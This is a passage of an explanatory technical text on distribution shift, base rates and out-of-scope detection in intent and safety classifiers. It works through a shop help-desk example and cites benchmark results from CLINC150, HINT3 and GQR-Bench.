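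When questions are ambiguous, label shift can occur without covariate shift. Suppose 10% of cancelling customers and 5% of returning customers write "I don't want it any more". Before the sale, cancellations are 5% of all questions and returns are 20%, so cancelling customers who write this account for 0.5% of all questions and returning customers who write it account for 1%. The sender therefore wants to cancel one time in three. After the sale, cancellations are 30% and returns are 15%, so the shares become 3% and 0.75%, and the sender wants to cancel four times in five. The best answer changes from return to cancellation, even though customers in each group write as they did before and the labels' meanings haven't changed.

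How a help desk's data was collected partly determines which description suits it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks by whether the text or the label came first, and lists intent classification among the tasks where either can come first. When a crowd worker is given an intent and writes a question to match, the label comes first, and it is natural for P(x|y) to hold steady while the intents become more or less common. When staff label messages from a log, the text comes first, and their labelling rule can stay fixed while the messages change.

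If a shop trains a classifier on crowdsourced questions and then tests it on labelled logs, any of the four factors may differ between the two datasets. Such cases are probably normal when a classifier moves from a curated benchmark to real users, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought they were rare and considered them impossible to solve. The calculations below change one thing at a time to make each effect visible, but most real cases are less simple.

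### Covariate shift and the mix of questions

Suppose the shop's classifier labels 98% of full sentences correctly but only 70% of fragments. The benchmark consists of 80% full sentences and 20% fragments, so its score is

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% = 92.4%

Customers on their phones send 30% full sentences and 70% fragments:

0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 70% = 78.4%

The classifier is as accurate on each type of question as before, so the 14-point fall in accuracy comes entirely from the change in the mix of question types.

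For any number of groups, accuracy is a weighted sum. If w_g is the share of questions in group g and a_g is the accuracy on that group, then

A = Σ_g w_g · a_g

With two groups, the fall in overall accuracy is the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups, here 0.5 × 28 points. A large change in the mix therefore doesn't lower overall accuracy if the classifier is equally accurate on both groups. As long as the accuracy within each group carries over to users, overall accuracy also can't drop below that of the worst group, so a developer who publishes the worst group's 70% tells a buyer more than one who publishes only the overall 92.4%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a change in group shares as a separate type of shift, called sub-population shift.

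The formula also lets the shop predict its accuracy on user questions without labelling any of them. It needs only a sample of logged questions in which to count full sentences and fragments. It then gives each benchmark question the weight

w(x) = P_users(x) / P_benchmark(x)

Importance weighting estimates accuracy on real questions by weighting each benchmark question by its type's share of real questions divided by its share of the benchmark. The weight is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for a full sentence and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for a fragment. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the classifier gets 784 of the 800 full sentences and 140 of the 200 fragments right. The weighted count is 784 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5 = 294 + 490 = 784, which gives an estimated accuracy of 78.4%. This estimate is less certain than the original score because the 200 fragments now carry most of the weight. The 95% interval grows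 from ±1.6 points to about ±4.5.

The prediction is right only if three conditions hold. First, the labels must mean the same for users as in the benchmark. Second, every kind of question that users send must also occur in the benchmark, because otherwise the weight has a zero in the denominator. Questions that fit none of the classes break this condition. Third, the groups must capture whatever affects accuracy. If customers' fragments are full of typing errors and the benchmark's are not, the 70% doesn't carry over.

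Instead of choosing groups by hand, the shop could train a second classifier to tell benchmark questions from logged ones. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives a benchmark question probability p of coming from the log, the question's weight is p/(1 − p). But the second classifier uses every difference it detects between the samples, including irrelevant ones. If the chat software added a full stop to every message and the benchmark had none, the classifier would separate the two samples perfectly. The benchmark questions would then all get weights near zero, although full stops have nothing to do with intents.

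In *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) deal with this by asking the developer for simple rules, such as whether a text contains the word "not", and computing the weights from those rules alone. They tested this method on a BERT classifier for toxic comments, after resampling the test comments to change how many mentioned each of eight identity groups. The unweighted score differed from the true accuracy by 1.62 points. Weighting by group reduced the error to 0.12 points, and weighting with a second classifier reduced it to 0.03. This was an easy test because they created the shift by changing the group shares, which ensured that the conditions held.

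In a harder test, they used eight models' results on SNLI to predict the models' accuracy on MNLI. Both datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI draws on many more genres.

| Method | Average miss (points) | Largest miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted score | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Weights from a second classifier | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Weights from simple rules | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, on a test set designed to expose a weakness of models trained on SNLI, the prediction was off by 16.9 points with one rule and by 0.6 after four more were added. Chen and colleagues could see this improvement because they had labels for the target data. An organisation without labels cannot tell whether the error in its own estimate is closer to 16.9 points or to 0.6.

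### Label shift and the base rate

Under label shift, the groups are the classes. The wording within each class stays the same, so each class keeps its recall, and accuracy is the average of these recalls weighted by the new class shares. The shop's accuracy fell to 89% in this way when cancellations rose to 30% of questions. A class's precision can still change, because it also depends on how many questions from other classes there are to mislabel as that class.

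Suppose the shop adds a filter that flags abusive messages. It has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that it flags 5% of the harmless messages. Half the messages in its benchmark are abusive, but only 2% of those from customers are. Out of 10,000 messages, the counts are:

| | Benchmark | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 5,000 | 200 |
| Abusive and flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
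| Harmless messages | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmless but flagged | 250 | 490 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |

About 19 in 20 of the filter's flags are correct on the benchmark, but just over one in four are correct in use. Accuracy is still higher in use, because harmless messages are more common there and are easier for the filter to classify. But a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in use, because 98% of the messages are harmless.

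To get the general formula, let π be the share of positive messages (here, abusive ones), R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are positive and the filter flags RπN of them. It also flags F(1 − π)N of the rest. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

The ratio of correct to wrong flags is even simpler:

correct flags / wrong flags = (R/F) · π/(1 − π)

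This filter's recall divided by its false-positive rate, R/F, is 18. With equal classes, it makes 18 correct flags for each wrong one. When the positive class is 2% of the data, it makes 18 × 2/98, or 0.37. To get back to 18 at that share, the shop would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1% without losing recall. AUC, recall and the false-positive rate all stay the same under label shift, so they don't reveal the problem.

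*Bielik Guard* (2026) shows how much this matters with real messages. The researchers tested their own Polish safety classifier and several competitors on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. Annotators then checked every prompt that a classifier had flagged. The precision below is calculated from the two published rates, taking both as shares of all 3,000 prompts.

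| Classifier | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 2.83% | 0.63% | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.87% | 4.70% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 19.37% | 17.17% | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 17.90% | 16.50% | 7.8% |

The classifiers correctly flagged similar shares of the prompts, between 1.4% and 2.2% (the first column minus the second). They differ mainly in how many harmless prompts they also flagged. Nobody checked the unflagged prompts, so recall is unknown, and a classifier that flags few prompts, like Bielik Guard, may have missed many harmful ones.

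Benchmarks for the same task can have almost the opposite label proportions. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a Polish safety classifier on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial prompts of which 97% carry the label "crime". A program that flags every prompt only as crime gets an F1 of 0.91 on this set when the counts for all five categories are pooled. A threshold that suits one base rate can be useless at another. Górski and colleagues used part of this set to choose their classifier's thresholds, and with those thresholds the classifier flagged crime in every safe text.

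The shop can estimate its base rate without labelling any messages. The filter flags a share q = Rπ + F(1 − π) of customers' messages, and solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

If it flags 6.7% of them, π is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They tabulate how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class (the confusion matrix) and solve the resulting equations for the class shares. They prove that this works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided the matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that R and F differ.

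But the method relies on label shift being the only change. If customers' harmless messages are slightly more unusual than those in the benchmark and the filter flags 6% of them instead of 5%, the estimate comes out at 3.2% when the true share is 2%. When positives are rare, a small error in F has a large effect on the estimate.

### Concept shift and disagreement about labels

Suppose a benchmark's labelling guide and a company's policy disagree on 5% of customers' questions, such as the one about the money for a returned parcel. A classifier that follows the guide perfectly is right 95% of the time by the company's policy. More training on the benchmark can't help, because those examples all teach the guide's answer. A classifier that gets 96% of customers' questions right by the guide could be anywhere from 91% to 99% accurate by the policy, depending on how many of its errors fall on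 the disputed questions and match the policy.

Safety classifiers often face this problem because each one has its own list of forbidden content. *Bielik Guard*'s annotators therefore judged the flagged prompts separately under each classifier's own categories, so the same flag could be correct for one classifier and a false alarm for another. This is fair to every classifier, but an operator who applied its own policy would get different results. The labels in BAN-PL, one of the public datasets that Górski and colleagues used, record moderation decisions, not whether the text contains harmful language. Their classifier did worse than Bielik Guard on BAN-PL but better on two of the other three public datasets. The texts also differ between these datasets, so the labels may not be the reason.

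Concept shift cannot be detected without labels from users. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme example of a world where all cats are now called dogs and all dogs are called cats. The pictures haven't changed, so analysing them cannot reveal that every answer is now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

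One way to handle a change of concept is to include the policy in the input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes adding a marker for the domain or task to each text, which turns a change of concept into a change of input. With a large language model, the shop could put its rule about returned parcels in the prompt. P(y|x) then stays the same when the rule changes, because x includes the rule, though the model still has to apply it correctly.

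Labels from both sides make it possible to test which kind of shift caused a loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does this for a classifier of toxic comments whose accuracy was 1.3% lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. The test gave evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5% for some subgroup of at least 5% of the comments (p = 0.00), but no evidence of such a loss from a change in labelling (p = 0.83). A high p-value doesn't prove that the labelling was the same, but the result suggests that the loss came from the topics of the comments rather than from how annotators labelled them.

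Labels can also vary within one company. Say that 80% of customers' questions have one clear intent, and that on the other 20% the staff split 60 to 40 between two intents. If one employee labels each test question, even the best possible classifier can expect to match only

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%

of the labels. The general limit is the average over all questions of the largest P(y|x). Two employees who label the same questions independently would agree even less often, on 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.60² + 0.40²) = 90.4%. That is how a classifier could score above the annotators' agreement rate in HINT3.

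Suppose a benchmark excludes every question on which its annotators disagree. A perfect classifier can then score 100% on the benchmark but 92% on customers' questions. The labelling is the same in both cases, so the eight-point gap is covariate shift by definition. No improvement to the classifier will close it, but a clearer policy might, because it would give the staff a reason to choose the same label.

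### A limit on the error among users

All of these calculations assume that something stays the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that holds whatever has changed. It applies to classifiers with two classes and uses error rates, which are 1 minus accuracy. Without the terms for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

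Here h is the classifier, S is the source of the training data (the benchmark) and T is the target (users' questions). The left side, ε_T(h), is the error on users' questions, which the shop wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error on the benchmark.

The second term measures how much the benchmark questions differ from users' questions, ignoring their labels. H is the set of all classifiers that the training method could produce, such as every logistic regression over a given vocabulary. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of benchmark questions and some fraction of users' questions. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs in H, is ½ d(S, T).

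The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of benchmark error and error on user questions that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large if no classifier in H has low error on both.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. The error of h among users is at most the error of h* there plus the share of users' questions on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most their rate of disagreement on the benchmark plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of d.
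3. Wherever h and h* disagree on the benchmark, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The limit can be far above the actual error. In the earlier example of full sentences and fragments, treated as a two-class task, if H contains two classifiers that agree on all full sentences and disagree on all fragments, they disagree on 20% of the benchmark and 70% of users' questions. The second term is then 50 percentage points. The benchmark error is 7.6%, so the limit is at least 57.6%, while the actual error on users' questions is 21.6%. The limit is this high because it must also hold for a classifier that gets every fragment wrong, and this one gets most of them right.

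Estimating d from samples of text makes the limit looser still. With m unlabelled texts from each side, the full theorem adds

4 √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are, and 1 − δ is the probability that the statement holds. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon reviews with V = 1,601 and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. For those numbers and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. They say themselves that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers.

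Instead they used the theory to estimate which sources are closer. They trained a linear classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another and turned its error into a rough distance, with a lower error meaning a greater distance. Training on more distant product types led to more errors on reviews of clothing, so the distance was informative, but it doesn't reliably predict accuracy. Larson and Shah's short and long film sentences were almost perfectly separable, yet sentiment accuracy didn't drop.

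The shop could compute such a distance from its logs, but it cannot compute λ without labels, because λ includes the error of h* on users' questions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from another source. They left λ out for the Amazon reviews, reasoning that one classifier that gives positive words positive weights should work for every product.

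A help desk can't assume the same. If customers ask exactly the benchmark's questions but the company's policy labels 5% of them differently, d is zero. λ is still at least 0.05, because any answer to one of those questions is wrong under either the benchmark's rules or the company's. If every label is swapped, d is still zero and λ is 1.

Later versions of the bound replace λ with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the source's labels and the target's labels for the same inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this measure is undefined when users send questions that could never occur in the benchmark, because the benchmark's data provide no information about how to label them.

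Their own bound pairs benchmark examples with nearby target examples and compares the labels within each pair. It covers more than two classes, and they give a method for estimating it from samples. The bound assumes that the classifier's output changes only gradually between similar inputs. They tested it on enzymes and images, not on text. The estimate also needs labelled examples from both the benchmark and the target. A team that has these can measure its accuracy on users' questions directly, and would use the bound only to find out how much of the loss comes from the questions and how much from the labels.

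## Questions that belong to none of the classes

The third premise, that every user question fits one of the classes, was false for 42% to 72% of the messages that HINT3 took from live chatbots. How much this matters depends on what a classifier does with a question that has no correct class.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier always ranks one of its classes highest, even when none of them fits, as with the gift-card question. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) split CLINC150's 150 intents into two halves and trained a classifier on one of them. The classifier correctly labelled 96.8% of the test questions from that half and 0% from the other, because it had no output for the other half's labels.

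A threshold would solve the problem if out-of-scope questions always got low scores. They don't. Suppose a customer asks the shop "do you sell parcel tape". In the shop's logistic regression, let "parcel" have a weight of 2.1 for delivery, 0.3 for return and 0 for the other three intents, and let every other word in the question have a weight of 0. With constants of 0, delivery's softmax share is

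exp(2.1) / (exp(2.1) + exp(0.3) + 3) = 8.17 / 12.52 = 0.65

The share of 0.65 is above the shop's threshold of 0.5, so the customer gets an answer about deliveries. Softmax shares depend only on the differences between the scores, so a share of 0.65 means that delivery fits better than the other four intents, but not that it fits well. "Do you sell gift cards" contains no word with a weight, so each intent gets a share of 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the classifier rejects the question.

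If the customer writes "parcel" twice, the scores double and delivery's share rises to 0.93. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, behave similarly. Their scores are piecewise linear in the input, and their confidence is almost always high far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) states the result as a limit, in which the share of one class tends to 1 as an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers.

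But this result explains little about chatbots, because users don't multiply their questions and encoders like BERT are not piecewise linear. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such simple cases are misleading for deep networks. On its account, confidence depends on how strongly an input shows the features that distinguish the training classes, and on how familiar the combination of those features is. If that is right, the questions most likely to get past a confidence threshold are those that resemble one of the classes, like the one about parcel tape, rather than the strangest ones.

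### Two abilities with one name

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two abilities. OOD generalisation means correctly classifying an in-scope question with new wording, for example assigning "wheres my stuff" to delivery. OOD detection means recognising that a question belongs to none of the classes. The transfer gap, the loss of accuracy on labelled questions from a new source, measures only generalisation.

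The two abilities can conflict, because good generalisation requires ignoring unfamiliar wording, while many detectors rely on it. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on both out-of-scope questions and reworded in-scope ones. It treated 38 of BANKING77's intents as in scope and the other 39 as out of scope, and used a language model to paraphrase 500 in-scope questions without changing their intent. One detector measured a question's distance from the in-scope training questions in a language model's internal representation. Its threshold allowed it to reject about 5% of ordinary in-scope questions.

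This detector rejected only 18% of the out-of-scope questions, but it rejected all of the paraphrases, which a bank using it should answer. It would probably reject fewer of customers' own rewordings, since paraphrases by a single language model may share a style that makes them easy to detect.

Detection benchmarks can reward a detector for rejecting text that users may want classified. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They counted a detector as correct when it flagged Yelp reviews of businesses as out-of-distribution, and the best detectors reached an AUC of about 0.98. But Yelp reviews are also positive or negative, so someone using the classifier might well want them labelled.

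Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure a model's uncertainty or an input's distance from the training data, rather than whether the input is out of distribution, and that larger models and more data don't fix this. The shop's questions illustrate the difference. "I sent it back, where's my money?" is in scope, but a classifier may give return and refund similar scores. "Still nothing" is also in scope but is unlike any of the training questions. "Do you sell parcel tape" is out of scope, yet it gets a high score.

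Whether a question is in scope can depend on what happens after it is classified. For example, a customer might ask a shop, "Can my neighbour take the parcel?" The question is in scope if the delivery intent leads to an employee who handles deliveries, but out of scope if it leads to an automatic tracking link, which doesn't answer it. The text is the same in both cases, so a detector can only get it right if the shop has decided what the intent covers.

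### CLINC150 and its out-of-scope questions

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019) introduced CLINC150 because every example in existing datasets belonged to one of the labelled classes. Of its 23,700 queries, 22,500 are in scope, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries for each of 150 intents. The other 1,200 are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents, and 1,000 of them are in the test set.

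Crowd workers wrote all the queries. They wrote some of the out-of-scope ones by mistake, while trying to write a query for one of the intents. They wrote the rest in response to prompts about topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and other sites, with at most four queries from each prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written to be out of scope really were, so people who knew the intents well had to check them. The distinctions are subtle, since "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope but asking the assistant to text mom is in scope.

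BERT had the best in-scope accuracy, 96.9% with an added out-of-scope class and 96.2% with a threshold. Its out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries it rejected, was only 40.3% with the added class and 52.3% with the threshold. Increasing the out-of-scope training queries from 100 to 250 raised recall with the added class to 59.2%. The Rasa platform had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%, and an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%.

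Because the same crowd process produced both kinds of query, they are similar in style, and a detector can't separate them by style alone. That makes the test demanding in one respect. But the process also leaves out much of what a live chatbot receives, such as the messages in other languages in HINT3. Out-of-scope queries are also much rarer in CLINC150, at 18% of the test set. If s is the out-of-scope share, A the in-scope accuracy and R the out-of-scope recall, then the share of messages a system handles correctly is

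(1 − s) · A + s · R

Rodrigues and Vas repeated the CLINC150 test with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a large language model. They trained RoBERTa on the full training set, including 250 out-of-scope queries. They gave Claude the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", but no training examples. The last two columns below show the formula's results for the out-of-scope shares of CLINC150 and Curekart, the HINT3 chatbot for fitness supplements. All figures are percentages.

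| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Handled correctly, 18% out of scope | Handled correctly, 54% out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with threshold (2019) | 96.2 | 52.3 | 88.2 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa with added class (2026) | 96.0 | 58.1 | 89.1 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2026) | 89.2 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 87.3 |

RoBERTa and Claude are practically tied on the benchmark, but they would be 12 points apart at Curekart's share of out-of-scope questions if their accuracy on each type of question stayed the same. Although RoBERTa scored 96% on in-scope questions, it would handle only about three quarters of all messages correctly, even if the wording of in-scope questions didn't change. Claude was much slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per question compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and it cost $0.25 per thousand questions.

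### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is to reject more questions by raising the threshold. Suppose the shop labels 1,000 logged messages and finds that 600 are in scope and 400 are not. It then tries three thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | In-scope messages given the right intent | Out-of-scope messages rejected | Total handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 564 (94%) | 160 (40%) | 724 |
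| 0.7 | 534 (89%) | 260 (65%) | 794 |
| 0.9 | 468 (78%) | 340 (85%) | 808 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7, the shop loses 30 correct answers and avoids 100 wrong ones. Going from 0.7 to 0.9, it loses another 66 correct answers and avoids another 80 wrong ones.

If only 100 of the 1,000 messages were out of scope and the percentages stayed the same, the totals would be 886, 866 and 787, so the lowest threshold would be best. If s is the out-of-scope share, raising the threshold increases the total only when s times the gain in out-of-scope recall is larger than (1 − s) times the loss in in-scope accuracy. For the step from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain is 25 points and the loss is 5, so s must be above 5/30, or about 17%.

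A developer who tunes the threshold on a benchmark with few out-of-scope questions will therefore set it too low for a chatbot that gets many. Larson and colleagues chose their threshold on a validation set with 3,000 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries. If they maximised plain accuracy, out-of-scope queries counted for only about 3% of the score, which may partly explain the low recall.

The total also weights both kinds of error equally. Larson and colleagues consider a wrong rejection the lesser problem, because the user can try again, whereas a wrong acceptance produces a completely wrong answer. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, give more weight to wrong rejections. They developed out-of-scope detection for IBM's chatbot platform, whose customers judge a chatbot by how many conversations it resolves without a human.

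A shop that has no out-of-scope examples can set the threshold from in-scope questions alone, as Li, Wang and colleagues did in *SCOPE*. It decides what share ε of in-scope questions it is willing to reject, scores M of them, and puts the threshold where about that share would fail. The probability of rejecting a new in-scope question is then at most

ε + 1/(M + 1)

With ε = 5% and M = 999, this is 5.1%. The guarantee holds only if new in-scope questions come from the same source as the M questions. If the shop took those M questions from a benchmark, questions from customers who write differently could be rejected far more often, as the paraphrases in *SCOPE* were. The method also doesn't limit how many out-of-scope questions are accepted.

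### Adding a "none of these" class

Another remedy is to collect out-of-scope questions and train the classifier to recognise them as an extra class. But such questions share no common subject, so any collection covers only part of their range.

Qian and colleagues measured the effect on eight public intent datasets. Where a dataset had no out-of-scope examples, they removed some of its intents from the list and used the questions for those intents as the extra class. The resulting classifiers caught only 32.7% of out-of-scope questions from other domains, but 92.8% of test questions of the same kind as those in the extra class. A developer who tested only with such questions would greatly overestimate how well the extra class works.

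Their own method finds the training question most similar to the new one and reduces the intent score as the distance between them grows. At large distances, it multiplies the score by 1 minus the distance. A score of 0.65 at a distance of 0.7 becomes 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195, just below the platform's default threshold of 0.2.

This method caught 80.8% of the out-of-scope questions of the kind it had trained on and 71.4% of those from other domains. In-scope accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 90.4% for the extra class. On HINT3's real user questions, it raised out-of-scope recall from 41.2% to 54.9% but lowered in-scope accuracy from 74.7% to 69.4%. The HINT3 figures aren't comparable with the dataset's original results, because Qian and colleagues had moved some of its intents out of scope.

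### Measuring distance from the training examples

A detector can also use distance alone. Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa on headlines from seven news categories and compared eight detection methods. The best was the distance to the nearest training examples. Its AUC, here the chance that a random out-of-scope text is farther away than a random in-scope one, depended on the type of text:

| Out-of-scope texts | Nearest-neighbour distance | Highest softmax share |
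|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories of the same site | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Posts on Twitter | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Film and business reviews (three datasets) | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Texts in other languages | 1.00 | 0.95 |

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also found that out-of-scope texts are much harder to detect when they share the style of in-scope ones. Business chatbots often face this problem. People mostly ask a shop's chatbot about shopping, so even the out-of-scope questions tend to resemble the in-scope ones.

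Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, divided each intent's training questions into two clusters and gave each cluster a radius. Their system rejects any question that lies outside every cluster. In a test with three quarters of CLINC150's intents in scope, its out-of-scope F1 was 87.1, the best of the eight methods compared and 1.1 points above the runner-up. But its F1 on the in-scope intents was 66.3, compared with 88.4 for the runner-up.

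Xu and colleagues attribute weak in-scope results to the small models that assign the intents after the boundary check. The boundary may also be too tight. They set each radius to the mean distance between the cluster's centre and its training questions, plus half a standard deviation. If those distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of the training questions would lie outside their own cluster's boundary.

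A chatbot that looks up its answers can check whether its sources answer a question, as well as whether the question is on-topic. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a live assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A language model first labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. For on-topic messages, the system searches its documentation, and its instructions require the answering model to state when the passages it finds are insufficient. This second check can catch questions that pass the topic filter but have no answer in the documentation.

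### GQR-Bench and the results of 2026

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduced GQR-Bench to compare language models, small classifiers and safety filters on the same task. Each system must send a query to law, finance or healthcare, or reject it. Each domain has about 9,600 training queries and 3,000 test queries.

The out-of-scope test data come from seven other datasets, and the routers may not train on any of them. Three contain toxic, offensive or hateful English posts, one contains offensive Danish posts, and one contains Slovak hate speech. The last two contain harmless questions, one about machine learning and the other about general knowledge. The main score is the harmonic mean of in-scope accuracy and the out-of-scope rejection rate, so a router can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

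Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) added 22 open-weight language models in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*. The table combines results from both studies. All values except the score are percentages.

| Router | Year | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2026 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
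| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 95.7 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 2025 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.90 | 2025 | 90.9 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 2025 | 93.7 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| fastText | 2025 | 95.8 | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 2026 | 37.3 | 99.8 | 54.3 |
| BERT, threshold 0.99 | 2025 | 99.9 | 19.8 | 33.1 |

BERT has almost perfect in-scope accuracy but accepts four out of five out-of-scope queries. On a benchmark without such queries, it would have ranked first in this table. Its training used a separate yes-or-no score for each of the three domains instead of softmax, so all three scores could have been low. BERT still gave most out-of-scope queries a score above 0.99 for at least one domain.

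WideMLP is a small neural network that works on word counts. Raising its threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 lowered in-scope accuracy by 9 points but improved rejection of out-of-scope questions by 18 points. WideMLP took under 4 milliseconds per query, compared with 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 667 for GPT-4o-mini, which ran on a remote server.

Safety filters were a poor substitute for a router. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 93.3% of the posts in one hate-speech dataset but only 0.1% of the general-knowledge questions, because it is built to detect harmful content and those questions are harmless. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-4o-mini, rejected 88.1% of out-of-scope queries on average but accepted only 72.6% of in-scope ones.

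The 2026 study describes the benchmark as nearly saturated, with the three best models scoring within half a point of one another. Smaller models such as Granite 4 Tiny often failed by rejecting in-scope questions. Adding a few solved examples to Granite 4 Tiny's prompt raised its in-scope accuracy from 37.3% to 94.9% but lowered its rejection rate for out-of-scope questions from 99.8% to 67.2%.

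A router can score well on GQR-Bench without being able to recognise the out-of-scope questions a help desk gets. Most of the benchmark's out-of-scope texts are abusive posts, which differ from questions about law or finance in style as well as subject. In CLINC150, the same crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope queries, which removes this stylistic cue.

A model that rejects most out-of-scope texts on one task can also reject far fewer on another. On GQR-Bench, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 94.9% of out-of-scope texts and Mistral 7B rejected 99.3%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports a test in which language models were allowed to reject documents that fitted none of sixteen document types. Across the prompts tested, GPT-OSS 20B rejected at most 64.2% of these documents and Mistral 7B at most 20.1%.

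## Shortcuts that raise the benchmark score and fail on users

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the benchmark but not in the task as a whole, like "please" in the shop's cancellation questions. It violates the last of the four premises, that the cues a classifier relies on also predict the label for users' questions.

### How training comes to favour one cue

Suppose the shop trains a classifier on only two intents, payment and delivery, with 100 questions each. Of the payment questions, 80 contain "COD" (cash on delivery) and the other 20 contain "card". Each delivery question contains one of ten words, such as "late" or "where", and each word occurs in ten questions. All other words occur equally often in both intents, so we can ignore them.

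With two intents, one weight per word is enough. A positive weight counts towards payment and a negative one towards delivery, and a score of z gives payment the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Every weight starts at zero, so the model at first gives payment a probability of 0.5 for every question and is off by 0.5 each time. If the algorithm adds up the changes over all 200 questions and multiplies them by a step size of 0.02, the first pass gives

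COD: 0.02 × 80 × 0.5 = 0.8

late: −0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = −0.1

A customer writes "my COD order is late". This is a delivery question, but the classifier gives it a score of 0.7, which corresponds to a 0.67 probability of payment. More training doesn't help. Both weights keep growing in size, ever more slowly, but the weight on "COD" stays larger. The difference between their sizes approaches ln(80/10), or 2.1, so the probability of payment rises towards 80/90, or 0.89.

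The classifier still gets every held-out question right, because no question in that collection is about a late COD order. With a weight of 1 for "COD" and −2 for "late", it would get all of those questions right and the customer's question too, but nothing in the training data favours those weights. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) similarly describes a shortcut as a simpler rule that happens to agree with the training inputs.

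### Cues that come from the writers

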